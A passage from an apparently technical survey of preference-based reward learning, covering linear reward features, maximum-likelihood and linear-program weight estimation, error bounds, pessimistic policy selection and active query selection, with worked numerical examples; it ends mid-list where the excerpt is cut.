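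If the features are frozen, a program can sum them once for each run and store the result, so testing a new weight vector takes only one short dot product per run. Brown and colleagues used 66 comparisons to draw 100,000 plausible weight vectors in about five minutes on a laptop. They estimate that an older method would need more than ten hours for a single candidate reward, because it has to train a policy to test each one. Policies trained on the average learned reward beat the best recorded run in all five games. In Beam Rider, they scored 5,505 on average, while the best recording scored 1,332.

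The 66 comparisons cover every pair of the 12 recordings, and the feature differences among 12 trajectories span at most 11 directions. The comparisons therefore give no information about the weights along at least 53 of the 64 directions, where the weights depend only on assumptions. This helps explain why the idle Beam Rider policy had such a high average predicted score. The spread of its predicted scores was a warning sign, since the fifth percentile was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the best trained policy.

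In another game, Breakout, an idle policy also had a high predicted score despite all the comparisons among the original 12 recordings. Brown and colleagues corrected this error by adding one idle run, ranked below the recordings, and one good run, ranked above them. The idle policy's mean prediction fell from 41.2 to −5.0.

Learning features in advance also helps when each person answers few questions. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) compares frozen features, learned from people's exploratory actions, with a large network trained from raw inputs on each user's own rankings. The frozen features scored 0.940 for sounds and 0.971 for movements. The large network scored 0.902 for sounds and 0.569 for movements, where it overfitted badly.

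In language models, the trajectory is a written response, and the same separation of features from weights allows a reward to fit one person. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) learn a shared set of features from many people's comparisons of responses. For a new user, they freeze these features and fit only that user's weights, which is again a small classification problem that needs few examples. The benefit over a single reward for everybody grew with the number of raters and how much they disagreed.

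Their theory indicates whose comparisons to collect for the shared model. With m raters who answer n questions each, the error bound depends on

(1/m) × [(variation within raters)/n + variation between raters].

Asking each rater more questions shrinks only the first term in the brackets, so if m stays fixed, some error remains however many they answer. For a fixed total number of questions, the bound is lowest when as many raters as possible answer one question each. This advice concerns how well the sample represents the population, though, and one answer gives very little information about an individual's weights.

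A linear head, a set of weights applied to the internal numbers of a larger network, can be trained without human comparisons. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trains one on a frozen network that processes images and text. In one type of training pair, an image's original web caption is treated as better than a deliberately altered version. The frozen network limits what the head can detect, and the pairs determine what it rewards. The head can learn to prefer accurate captions from these caption pairs, but it can't learn from them how a particular person weighs accuracy against brevity.

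### Features taught by a person

People can also teach a missing feature directly through feature traces, which are movements along which the value of one feature steadily rises or falls. Bobu and colleagues proposed this in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020). To teach a robot arm to keep a cup upright, the person starts with the cup upside down and turns it until it is upright. To teach distance from a person, they place the arm right in front of somebody and move it away.

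A trace orders every pair of positions along it, so it holds much more information than a comparison. Twenty positions give 190 ordered pairs, all about the same feature, whereas a choice between two whole runs reflects all the features at once. A network learns the feature from such traces, and the robot then learns how much weight to give it. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to teaching each feature in turn before combining them, and reports that this reduces the data needed to learn a reward and improves generalisation. Participants found the teaching protocol intuitive.

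However, the person has to know which feature is missing and be able to make a movement that changes only that feature. Real traces also only approximately follow the assumed steady rise or fall. Even a perfect trace only ranks states. It shows that a cup tilted by 20 degrees is worse than one tilted by 10, but not whether it is twice or ten times as bad, and a weighted sum depends on that difference.

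### Features proposed by a language model

EARS, the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues that turns trajectory weights into step rewards, also automates the choice of features. It never runs the robot or simulator to collect trajectories. The procedure has five steps:

1. One language model plays a person with a stake in the task and another plays a facilitator. They receive a description of the task and of the available measurements, list objectives that people might have, and discard those that nobody could measure.
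2. The models write each remaining objective as a short computer function that gives a number for every step.
3. They guess a plausible range for each feature's sum. If a step's value lies between a and b, the sum over H steps lies between Ha and Hb. Features that don't accumulate, such as a flag for failure, keep their original range.
4. A program draws random values within these ranges. Each resulting vector stands for an imagined trajectory. The program picks pairs that differ in at most two features, and a labeller chooses the better of each pair.
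5. The learner fits one weight per feature and applies the weights to the features of each real step.

For a policy on pandemic restrictions, a question might compare few critical cases under long, strict restrictions with more cases under milder ones. Because the program varies the features independently, it can separate features that always occur together in real runs. In the tray example, it would add a metre without adding any close steps, whatever the room's layout.

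Many imagined trajectories could never happen. If one feature is the share of the population in critical condition, with a range of 0 to 1 per step, its sum over 192 steps ranges from 0 to 192. Drawing the sum uniformly from that range gives 96 on average, equivalent to half the population being critically ill at every step. Questions about such trajectories are still informative if a person's preferences are linear, because the trade-off between features is the same everywhere. Otherwise, the weights may fit catastrophes better than ordinary runs.

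Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured the results with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced. It compares two rankings of the same trajectories, here one by the learned reward and one by the true reward. Let P be the number of pairs that both rank the same way, Q the number they rank in opposite ways, and X and Y the numbers of pairs tied only in the first or only in the second. The coefficient is

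(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)].

The coefficient ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Without ties, it equals the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly, so a coefficient of 0.85 means that 92.5 per cent of pairs are ranked correctly. It can also use a person's choices in place of a true reward. In the Lunar Lander study, six participants who saw the coefficient after each adjustment ended up with weights that produced a 63 per cent success rate, compared with 20 per cent for those who didn't see it.

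The main alternative to EARS that also avoids running the environment is to ask a language model to write the whole reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave both methods the same realistic description of the objectives, which a language model used in EARS to label the imagined pairs. On an insulin-dosing task whose true reward put health first, EARS scored 0.85 and direct prompting 0.27. With a second reward that put more emphasis on cost, the scores were 0.89 and 0.79. When the true reward was the average speed of traffic, they were 0.95 and 0.94. A language model can write down a single objective easily enough, and EARS had its largest advantage on a reward that required balancing several. However, EARS did worse than prompting on a traffic reward that combined speed with safe distances. All these figures are averages of only three repetitions.

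Using the simulator's raw measurements instead of the proposed features lowered the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.44 for the first insulin reward and from 0.71 to 0.07 for the second. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the drop to redundant and irrelevant measurements, which led to questions that revealed nothing about the objective. The form of the measurements may also have contributed, because blood sugar can be too high or too low and no weight on the raw reading can penalise both.

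The researchers also compared EARS with two neural networks trained on real trajectories. One received the measurements from every step and needed substantially more comparisons than EARS. The other received the sums of those measurements, and EARS usually matched or beat it. Because both networks worked from raw measurements, the result doesn't separate the benefit of a linear score from the benefit of better features. EARS also had an advantage because labeling imagined pairs required a version of the true reward that accepts summed features, and the researchers fitted this version to the same trajectories they later used for evaluation.

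A high coefficient doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Tien and colleagues' reaching reward ranked 96.6 per cent of unseen pairs correctly, which would give a coefficient of about 0.93 if there were no ties, but an arm trained on it still spun in place. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train policies on the rewards that EARS learned, because that would have taken a lot of resources.

The labels for the imagined trajectories came from a true reward or a language model, not from humans. Both can work with a list of summed numbers, but people usually compare trajectories by watching them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people could judge an imagined trajectory, which they cannot watch and which may be physically impossible.

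## Estimating the weights from a fixed set of comparisons

Once the features are settled, the designer has a list of n comparisons and wants a single weight vector from it. For comparison i, let x_i be the winning trajectory's features minus the losing trajectory's, so that x_i equals either ΔΦ or −ΔΦ. Logistic regression, introduced earlier, makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is called maximum likelihood, and it amounts to minimising the loss

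ℓ(w) = average of log(1 + e^(−w·x_i)) over the comparisons,

where each term is the negative logarithm of σ(w·x_i), the probability of the person's actual choice. The regression has no intercept, because an intercept would represent a habit of picking whichever trajectory comes first.

The gradient of the loss is

∇ℓ(w) = −average of σ(−w·x_i) x_i.

The factor σ(−w·x_i) is the probability that the model gave to the answer the person rejected. Gradient descent moves the weights towards the features of each comparison's winner, and moves them more when the model gave that winner a low probability.

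In the tray example, suppose the weights start at (1, 0), which ignores people, and the person picks B over A. Then x = (3, 0) − (4, 2) = (−1, −2). The model gave B a probability of σ(−1) ≈ 0.27, so the factor is 0.73. A step of size 0.5 gives

w = (1, 0) + 0.5 × 0.73 × (−1, −2) ≈ (0.63, −0.73).

The probability of B rises to 0.70. A logistic step has the same direction as the update of Jain and colleagues, which adds the whole difference, but the logistic step shrinks as the model gives the answer a higher probability. The factor for the next step is only 0.30.

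The loss's matrix of second derivatives is the average of σ(w·x_i)σ(−w·x_i) x_i x_iᵀ. Its quadratic form at any vector v is the average of σ(w·x_i)σ(−w·x_i)(v·x_i)², which cannot be negative, so the loss is convex and any point where the gradient is zero is a global minimum. The matrix is Σ with each pair weighted by the slope of σ at its score gap, so the loss is constant along every direction in the null space of Σ.

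With only one answer, the descent never finishes, because each further step in the direction of (−1, −2) makes the choice of option B more probable and the loss approaches zero without reaching a minimum. The same happens with any number of comparisons if some weight vector ranks every pair correctly, because doubling that vector always lowers the loss. Placing a limit B on the length of w ensures that a minimum exists. If the person instead answers the same question 100 times and picks option B 73 times, the loss has a minimum wherever w₁ + 2w₂ ≈ −1.

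### A linear program for answers without errors

If the person never errs, the weights only have to satisfy w·x_i > 0 for every comparison. A linear program can find such weights:

maximise m, subject to w·x_i ≥ m for every i and −1 ≤ w_j ≤ 1 for every weight.

The number m is the smallest gap by which a winner beats a loser. Without the limits on the weights, m could grow without bound, because the scale of the weights is arbitrary. The program has d + 1 unknowns, and standard solvers handle it quickly.

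The three error-free answers considered earlier have differences (−1, −2), (1, 0) and (3, 1). The second answer requires m ≤ w₁ ≤ 1, so m can reach 1 only if w₁ = 1. The first answer then requires w₂ ≤ −1, so the solution is (1, −1). The answers alone allow any penalty between 0.5 and 3. The program returned a penalty of 1 partly because of the limits, since a penalty of 2 would give the same m if the limits allowed it. The designer can find the whole range by fixing w₁ at 1 and solving two more linear programs, one for the smallest w₂ and one for the largest.

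If the best m is zero, no weight vector ranks every pair correctly. Either the person made a mistake or a weighted sum of these features cannot express the preference. A common fix is to give each comparison an allowance ξ_i ≥ 0, require w·x_i ≥ 1 − ξ_i, and minimise the total allowance. This is also a linear program, and one wrong answer no longer rules out the true weights.

### A bound on the error

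Zhu and colleagues proved how fast maximum likelihood approaches the true weights when answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. Let ŵ be the estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ,

√[(ŵ − w)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(ŵ − w)] ≤ C √[(d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²].

If λ is zero, the left-hand side is the root-mean-square error in the predicted score gaps of the compared pairs. The bound therefore limits errors on questions like those the person answered, but does little to limit errors in other directions.

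On the right, d is the number of weights and n is the number of comparisons. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and keeping the same error with twice as many features takes about twice as many. Greater confidence takes few extra comparisons, because lowering δ from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent only raises log(1/δ) from 3.0 to 6.9. C is a constant that does not depend on the problem, and the proof does not give its value. Adding λI to Σ, where λ is a small positive number and I is the identity matrix, gives an invertible matrix even if Σ has a null space.

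The remaining term, γ, measures how flat the logistic curve can get. The slope of σ at a gap g is 1/(2 + e^(−g) + e^g), which is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.0066 at a gap of 5. Where the curve is flat, gaps of different sizes produce nearly the same answers. For example, gaps of 5 and 6 give win probabilities of 99.3 and 99.8 per cent, and a learner needs many answers to tell these apart. If every feature vector has length at most L and the weights have length at most B, no option can score above LB, and the bound as stated uses

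γ = 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)).

Raising LB from 1 to 5 then multiplies the required number of comparisons by about 870. The written proof requires even more comparisons because it uses the slope at 2LB. It does so because two feature vectors of length L can differ by a vector of length 2L.

| | Slope at LB, as stated | Slope at 2LB, as in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| LB = 1 | 0.197 | 0.105 |
| LB = 5 | 0.0066 | 0.000045 |
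| Factor in comparisons | about 870 | about 5.3 million |

Trajectories make the problem worse, because features summed over H steps can be H times as long. For two trajectories from the same starting state, the proof uses the slope at 2HLB. With LB = 1, going from one step to four multiplies 1/γ² by about 98,000. Longer feature differences also enlarge Σ, but by a factor of at most H² = 16, which offsets little of that increase. Dividing the features by H doesn't help, since the weights must then be H times as large to produce the same scores.

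These are worst-case guarantees, and results on real data can be far better. The proof assigns every comparison the slope at the largest possible gap, but in the loss each pair has the slope at its own gap. A pair with a gap of 1 has a slope of 0.197, nearly 80 per cent of the maximum, however large the gaps between other trajectories are.

### When the estimate converges and the policy stays bad

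The greedy policy chooses the option with the highest estimated score, without allowing for error in the estimate. Zhu and colleagues constructed an example with four options in which this policy can stay bad however much data is collected, even though the error measured through Σ goes to zero. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The third feature is zero for every option, and its weight is included only because the weights must sum to zero.

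| Option | Features | True score | Estimated score after an unlucky answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The best option is a₄. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂, which differ only in the second feature. Only the remaining comparison, between a₂ and a₃, gives information about the first weight, w₁. The person prefers a₃ but picks a₂ with probability σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. If they pick a₂, maximum likelihood makes w₁ as large as the length limit permits, because no other comparison offsets the mistake. With B = 2 and w₂ estimated correctly at 0.1, w₁ is about 1.36. The greedy policy then picks a₁ and loses 1.0 compared with a₄.

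The expected loss in large samples is therefore about 0.27. The theorem's stated bound is a loss of at least 0.1 for every n above 1, although the written proof relies on a step that holds only for more than 500 comparisons. In simulations of the same example, with 10 to 500 comparisons and 100 repetitions for each sample size, the estimate also converged while the greedy policy stayed poor.

The error in w₁ is 2.36, but only one of the n comparisons involves w₁. With n = 1,000, it contributes √(2.36²/1,000) ≈ 0.07 to the average error, and this contribution shrinks as more comparisons of a₁ with a₂ arrive. The greedy policy still depends on w₁. Because it picks the option with the highest estimated score, it tends to choose options whose scores the learner has overestimated.

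### Pessimism

The remedy is to judge each policy by the lowest score it could plausibly have. The learner first forms a confidence set, which contains every weight vector within a distance f of the estimate, measured through Σ + λI. The radius f is the right-hand side of the error bound, so the set contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ. For a policy with mean features μ, the worst score in the set is

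(μ − v)·ŵ − f √[(μ − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ − v)].

The vector v is a fixed reference point, which can be zero for now. The square root measures coverage, meaning how well the compared pairs span the directions that matter for the policy. It is large if μ − v points in a direction that few comparisons tested. The learner picks the policy with the highest worst-case score.

To illustrate, let λ be zero and the radius 3/√n. After the unlucky answer, the four options have the following pessimistic scores.

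| Option | n = 100 | n = 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | −1.55 | −1.54 |
| a₂ | −1.64 | −1.64 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | −0.20 | 0.04 |

With 100 comparisons the learner picks a₃ and loses only 0.1, and with 2,500 it picks a₄ and loses nothing. The penalty on a₁ and a₂ does not shrink, because there is still only one answer about the first weight. A cautious rule like this would also have rejected the idle Beam Rider policy, because its predicted scores varied widely.

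Zhu and colleagues proved that the pessimistic policy's loss, compared with the best policy, is at most a constant times

f × √[(μ* − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ* − v)],

where μ* is the best policy's mean features. The argument is short. If the confidence set contains the true weights, the chosen policy is at least as good as its pessimistic score. That score is at least as high as the best policy's pessimistic score, since the learner picked the maximum. The loss therefore cannot exceed the gap between the best policy's true score and its pessimistic score, which is at most twice the radius times the coverage term.

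The data only have to cover the best policy, and bad policies can remain largely untested. If the data cover the best policy poorly but another policy well, the learner is still guaranteed to do at least nearly as well as that other policy.

No method can improve much on this rate. With more than six features and enough comparisons, every method loses at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem whose coverage term is at most Λ. The proof uses many separate situations, each with an option that might be slightly better than the usual choice but appears in only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons (2 per cent when Λ = 10). The lower bound does not contain γ, so it leaves open whether the exponential dependence on LB is necessary.

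Pessimism makes planning harder. The penalty depends non-linearly on the policy's overall mean features, so it does not split into per-step rewards, even when the features are additive. The learner also has to know the transition probabilities to compute those mean features. The method may not be directly usable when a neural network replaces the weighted sum. Zhu and colleagues see their result as justifying a common substitute in language-model training, a penalty that keeps the new policy close to the original one.

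### What the policy is compared with

The reference vector v matters even in the earlier example of two options with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Many comparisons of the two settle which is better, and Σ has a single non-zero entry, a 1 in the bottom right corner. But with v = 0 and λ = 0.01, the coverage term for the first option is √(1/0.01 + 1/1.01) ≈ 10, and it grows without limit as λ shrinks. This happens because the first feature cancels in every comparison. Setting v to (1, 0) leaves only the difference (0, 1), and the coverage term falls to about 1.

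Subtracting v lowers every policy's score by the same amount, so it never affects the greedy policy. It does affect the pessimistic policy, because the learner now ranks policies by how much they are sure to beat the reference. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

Their four-option example shows that this rule of thumb can fail. The most common option, a₂, appears in every comparison. Relative to a₂, the best option has features (−1, 1, 0), and the single answer about the first weight covers this direction badly. With the radius of 3/√n, a₄ gets a pessimistic score below −1 whatever that answer was, while a₂ scores 0. The learner therefore chooses a₂ or a₁ and loses at least 1.0 every time, which is worse than the greedy policy. The guarantee still holds, but its coverage term grows as √n and cancels the benefit of more data. A reference close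 to the policies that might be best, such as the mean features of a policy already known to work, is safer than one that is merely frequent.

### Rankings of more than two trajectories

A person can also rank K trajectories at once. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model is the Plackett–Luce model, in which the person fills first place, then second place from the remaining trajectories, and so on. At each stage, a trajectory's chance is proportional to the exponential of its score. Suppose the tray robot has a third run, C, that covers four metres without passing anybody. With w = (1, −1), the scores of C, B and A are 4, 3 and 2, and the ranking C, B, A has probability

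e⁴/(e⁴ + e³ + e²) × e³/(e³ + e²) ≈ 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49.

The learner can maximise this likelihood directly, or it can split the ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and run ordinary logistic regression, as OpenAI did for its language model InstructGPT. The second method wrongly treats the pairs as independent answers. It gives the same ranking a probability of σ(1) × σ(2) × σ(1) ≈ 0.47, because it also assigns some probability to cycles, which a ranking rules out.

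Zhu and colleagues showed that both methods converge to the true weights, and that the full likelihood has the smaller variance in large samples. In simulations with three random features, the full likelihood also had the smaller error, and its advantage was greater for rankings of nine items than for rankings of four. Their finite-sample bounds instead favor split pairs, because the bound for the full likelihood contains an extra factor of K⁴. They attribute this to a loose proof. Long rankings are also hard for people, and they cite a recommendation to rank no more than seven options.

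### Errors in the computed features

Everything so far assumes that the learner computes the features exactly. The tray robot may instead have a poor sensor and have to infer whether somebody is within one metre. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) analysed this situation in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*. Their learner keeps a belief, a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every observation using a learned model of state changes and sensor readings. It then averages each step's features over the belief. If the belief gives a 60 per cent probability that a person is near, the step adds 0.6 to the count of close steps.

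An error in the learned model distorts the belief at every step, and later updates can amplify earlier distortions. Zolnouri and Cayci proved that the expected belief error stays bounded if

(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

Here κ_P measures how much the possible next states from different current states overlap, and κ_Φ measures the same overlap for sensor readings. Both range from 0 to 1. With κ_P = 0.8 and κ_Φ = 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.5, and the accumulated error is at most twice the bound on the error that one step introduces. The condition requires the influence of past states to fade quickly. A robot arm whose next position follows almost exactly from its current one would have κ_P near zero and fail the condition, and the researchers acknowledge that it can be too strict in nearly deterministic settings.

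The resulting bound on the weights has three parts:

- a statistical error that shrinks as √(d/n)
- an error from the mistaken beliefs
- an error from the regularisation that keeps the estimate stable

More comparisons shrink only the first part of the bound. If ε is the average belief error, the other two parts together are of order √ε, so after roughly 1/ε comparisons, ignoring other constants, improving the model helps more than collecting further comparisons. The bound also contains the slope of σ at the largest possible gap between trajectories, so it has the same exponential dependence on the horizon as before.

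The learned weights can mask a systematic error in the model. If the model counts every close step as half a step, the learner compensates by doubling the penalty from −1 to −2. Its rankings stay correct until a better sensor fixes the count, which makes the doubled penalty too large. The analysis also assumes that the person's answers depend on what a perfect model would infer from the robot's observations. However, a person who watches the scene directly may penalise a close pass that the sensors missed.

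### Few labels on a large dataset

Often there are plenty of trajectories but few labels. In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) start from a fixed collection of unlabelled trajectories, choose pairs one at a time for labelling, then train a policy on the same collection without running the robot again. They use neural networks instead of linear scores.

Their method trains several reward networks on resampled answers, along with a value function V for each, which estimates future reward. It then looks for two trajectories and two value functions i and j that maximise

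|[V_i(τ₁) − V_j(τ₁)] − [V_i(τ₂) − V_j(τ₂)]|.

These are the pairs for which the candidates differ most on how much better one trajectory is. For linear scores, the corresponding quantity would be |(w_i − w_j)·ΔΦ| for two plausible weight vectors w_i and w_j. Using values instead of rewards is meant to avoid questions about details of the reward that don't affect the best policy.

The method applies pessimism by lowering the discount factor where the value estimates vary most, so that uncertain future rewards count for less. This is pessimistic only if rewards are positive, as the paper assumes. If future rewards were negative, discounting them more heavily would make an uncertain action look better.

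With ten answers per task, the method's normalised scores on ten simulated robot-arm tasks average 67.3 (the paper's table prints 65.3), compared with 57.0 for the next best method. The advantage was smaller on a set of maze tasks, 56.8 against 52.8. A separate test on seven arm tasks kept the discount rule and changed only how the program picked its questions. The average score was 58 with random questions, 57 with questions on which the reward networks disagreed, and 83 with questions chosen by the value criterion.

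Ten answers carry at most ten bits of information, so much of the performance must come from the unlabelled trajectories. Yang and colleagues checked this by training policies on the same data with a reward of zero everywhere. The answers made a large difference on a sweeping task, where the zero-reward policy scored 29.0 and their method scored 78.5, but almost none on a pushing task, where the scores were 57.5 and 59.1.

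## Choosing which trajectories to compare

A learner gets far more information from some pairs of trajectories than from others. An answer about which trajectory is better makes some weight vectors more plausible and others less, so a pair is informative only if the higher-scoring trajectory differs between plausible vectors.

Suppose the tray robot has narrowed the weights to four equally likely vectors. It can ask the person to compare a longer run with a shorter one, and it has two such pairs to choose from. In the first pair, the feature difference is (2, 2), so the longer run gains two metres and two close steps. In the second pair, the difference is (3.5, 2).

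| Weights | Gap for (2, 2) | Longer run wins | Gap for (3.5, 2) | Longer run wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.88 | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| (1, −0.5) | 1 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| (1, −1.5) | −1 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| (1, −2) | −2 | 0.12 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

If the person never errs, either answer to the (2, 2) question rules out two of the four vectors and so gives one bit of information. In the (3.5, 2) question, three vectors favour the longer run, so the answer has a three in four chance of ruling out only one vector, and it gives 0.81 bits on average.

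A yes-or-no question can guarantee ruling out at most half of the candidate weight vectors, so identifying one of N vectors takes at least log₂N questions. With four features, fixing the scale leaves three weights to find. If each could take 100 values, there would be a million vectors, and the robot would need at least 20 answers. Errors in the answers raise this number. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the (2, 2) question yields only 0.32 bits and the (3.5, 2) question 0.23, out of a maximum of 1 bit per answer.

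### Removing volume

Sadigh and colleagues chose questions by the volume their answers would remove. The learner keeps a probability distribution over w. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of every weight vector by the probability of that answer given the vector. The total then falls below 1, and the volume removed is the size of this drop before rescaling. As Bıyık and Sadigh restate the rule, the learner picks the pair of trajectories for which the smaller of the volumes removed by the two possible answers is largest.

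Let m be the chance that the first trajectory wins, averaged over the plausible vectors. The answer removes a fraction 1 − m of the volume if the first trajectory wins and m if it loses. The best question therefore has m = 1/2. The (2, 2) question removes half the volume whatever the person says, while the (3.5, 2) question has m = 0.72 and removes only 0.28 of it if the first trajectory wins.

In a driving simulator, this rule reached the desired reward faster than learners that did not choose their questions. The rule looks only one question ahead, but Sadigh and colleagues proved that, given ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best possible strategy, it removes at least a fraction 1 − ε of the volume that strategy would remove. For example, 2.3 times as many questions are enough to guarantee 90 per cent of that volume.

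However, a question can have m = 1/2 either because half the plausible vectors score one trajectory much higher and half score the other much higher, or because every vector scores the two equally. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a question with two copies of the same trajectory is optimal by the volume criterion. The following figures use the four weight vectors above.

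| Feature difference | Average chance m | Guaranteed volume removed | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.004 |
| (2, 2) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| (4, 4) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| (3.5, 2) | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best question usually gets stuck at another, more useful pair. The flaw also depends on the formula used to model the answers. To speed up their sampling, Bıyık and Sadigh replaced the logistic curve with min(1, e^g), where g is the score of the chosen trajectory minus that of the other. If the volume removal rule used this formula, two identical trajectories would remove no volume.

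### Questions that people find easy

The remedy in *Asking Easy Questions* is to maximise the expected information directly. For a question with possible answers q, this equals

(uncertainty about q) − (average uncertainty about q if w were known),

where uncertainty means Shannon entropy, measured in bits. The first term is large when the robot cannot predict the answer. The second is large when the person would hesitate too, and it counts against the question. For the (2, 2) pair the terms are 1 and 0.68, and for the (4, 4) pair they are 1 and 0.33. The larger pair asks about the same trade-off, but the person is less likely to get it wrong. Computing the information takes about as much work as computing the volume.

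Bıyık and colleagues first compared the two rules with simulated people, using 100 random weight vectors in each of four tasks. The program picked every question from 500,000 random pairs. It learned significantly faster with information gain in all four tasks, and the simulated people gave fewer wrong answers, especially early on.

The researchers also tried adding an "about equal" option. In their model, when two trajectories have the same score, people choose this option 46 per cent of the time and each trajectory 27 per cent of the time. The option helped volume removal, because a pair of identical trajectories was no longer the best question by its criterion, but learning was still faster with information gain.

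In the user study, 15 people answered questions about simulated driving and throwing, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. Each sequence had 30 questions, 15 from each rule, in random order. People rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three tasks. For driving and throwing, they also preferred the final trajectory planned with the weights learned from those questions. Before starting, participants ranked the features by importance to make their answers more consistent. People who have not thought about the features may therefore find both kinds of question harder.

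The robot can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking questions. If each question has a threshold in bits that reflects the effort of answering it, the robot should stop once no question would provide enough information to meet its threshold. At a threshold of 0.3 bits, for example, the (2, 2) question is still worth asking but the (3.5, 2) question is not. Setting the threshold is hard because it requires deciding how many bits would justify a minute of someone's time.

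Researchers disagree about whether information gain has a guarantee like that of volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues state one, and their proof relies on submodularity, the property that a question adds less the more questions accompany it. A later paper on choosing questions states that no guarantee is known, citing *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), which also repeats the comparison of the two rules with similar results. A likely reason is that ordinary submodularity concerns a set of questions fixed in advance, whereas the robot picks each question after seeing the previous answers.

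### Asking in batches

Selecting one question at a time can be slow. In Bıyık and Sadigh's five tasks, the person waited between 79 and 189 seconds on average for each new question. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore had the program choose ten questions at once, which cut the average wait to between 4 and 6 seconds. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of batching, because the batch method chose from a pool of pairs prepared beforehand, while the one-at-a-time method searched a continuous space of trajectories.

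Within a batch, the program cannot use the answer to one question to choose the next. Taking the ten most uncertain pairs works badly because they tend to be near-copies of one another. If the tray robot asks about (4, 4), asking about (3.9, 4) in the same batch adds little information. Of the four methods tested, successive elimination worked best. It starts with the 200 most uncertain pairs, then repeatedly finds the two whose feature differences are closest and discards the less uncertain one, until ten remain.

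In a simple simulated system, one-at-a-time selection learned the most per question, followed by successive elimination. One-at-a-time selection did poorly in two of the other tasks, which Bıyık and Sadigh attribute to the difficulty of its search problem. The guarantee for batches is much weaker than for single questions. With batches of ten, the method may need 23 times as many questions as the best strategy to remove 90 per cent as much volume, because the proof relies on only one question from each batch.

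Ten people each answered 150 questions chosen by successive elimination. With four features, 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving at a fixed speed, and about 100 gave reasonable results for throwing a ball at a basket. Their driving preferences were mostly alike, though one person preferred a collision to leaving the road.

Bıyık and Sadigh suggested replacing successive elimination with determinantal point processes, which are probability models that favour sets of dissimilar items. Bıyık did this with other colleagues in 2019, and Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh published a further journal paper on batch selection in 2024.

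### Asking only about what affects behaviour

All these rules are designed to identify the weights, but a learner can often rank policies without knowing them. Suppose the tray robot's only upcoming decision is between two runs that differ by (3.5, 2), and the person never errs. Asking the person to compare those two runs tells the robot which one to take. Maximizing information gain would lead it to ask the (2, 2) question instead, because that question yields 1 bit rather than 0.81. If the answer leaves the weights (1, −1.5) and (1, −2) possible, the robot still does not know which run to take.

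*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer specify which differences between weight vectors matter. A function f(w, w′) measures how similarly two vectors behave. The program chooses the question that maximises the expected value of f(w, w′) when both vectors are drawn from those still plausible after the answer. In the example, f could be 1 if the same run scores highest under both vectors and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is 1 after the (3.5, 2) question and 0.75 after the (2, 2) question. Information gain is the special case where f is the logarithm of a vector's probability.

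Another approach, maximum regret, searches for two plausible weight vectors whose best trajectories each score badly under the other vector, and shows the person those two trajectories. Ellis and colleagues point out that this requires finding the best trajectory for any given weights, which can take a lot of computation. Their own rule needs only f and the answer probabilities.

Ellis and colleagues tested the new rule on three tasks that involved transfer from one setting to another, using simulated people whose answers matched the true reward about 95 per cent of the time. The first was an artificial task with 15 features, 10 of which had a different distribution in the new setting. In the second, the program learned where to hold a spoon with one make of robot arm and applied the result to another make. In the third, it learned a linear score for writing quality from comments on a veterinary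 forum and then judged comments on a philosophy forum. They report that the new rule beat information gain in all three tasks, by up to 85 per cent.

Choosing f is less straightforward in practice than in theory. In the writing task, a version built to predict people's answers outperformed a version built to match rankings, even on the ranking measure. The designer must also know in advance what the new setting looks like, because f has to use trajectories from that setting.

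### Learning while acting

A program that selects questions usually needs trajectories it can simulate or replay, although EARS uses imagined ones. If a robot must physically carry out both runs, the choice of question also affects how well the robot performs, because an informative run can still be a bad one. Pacchiano and colleagues study a form of regret that accounts for this by adding, in each round, the average shortfall of the two policies the learner runs.

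Their algorithm, for known transition probabilities, keeps a matrix V that records which directions it has tested. V starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix. If μ and μ′ are the mean features of two policies, the uncertainty about their difference in score is proportional to

u(μ, μ′) = √[(μ − μ′)ᵀ V⁻¹ (μ − μ′)].

Each round has four steps:

1. Fit the weights ŵ to all answers so far by regularised logistic regression, keeping their length within a known limit.
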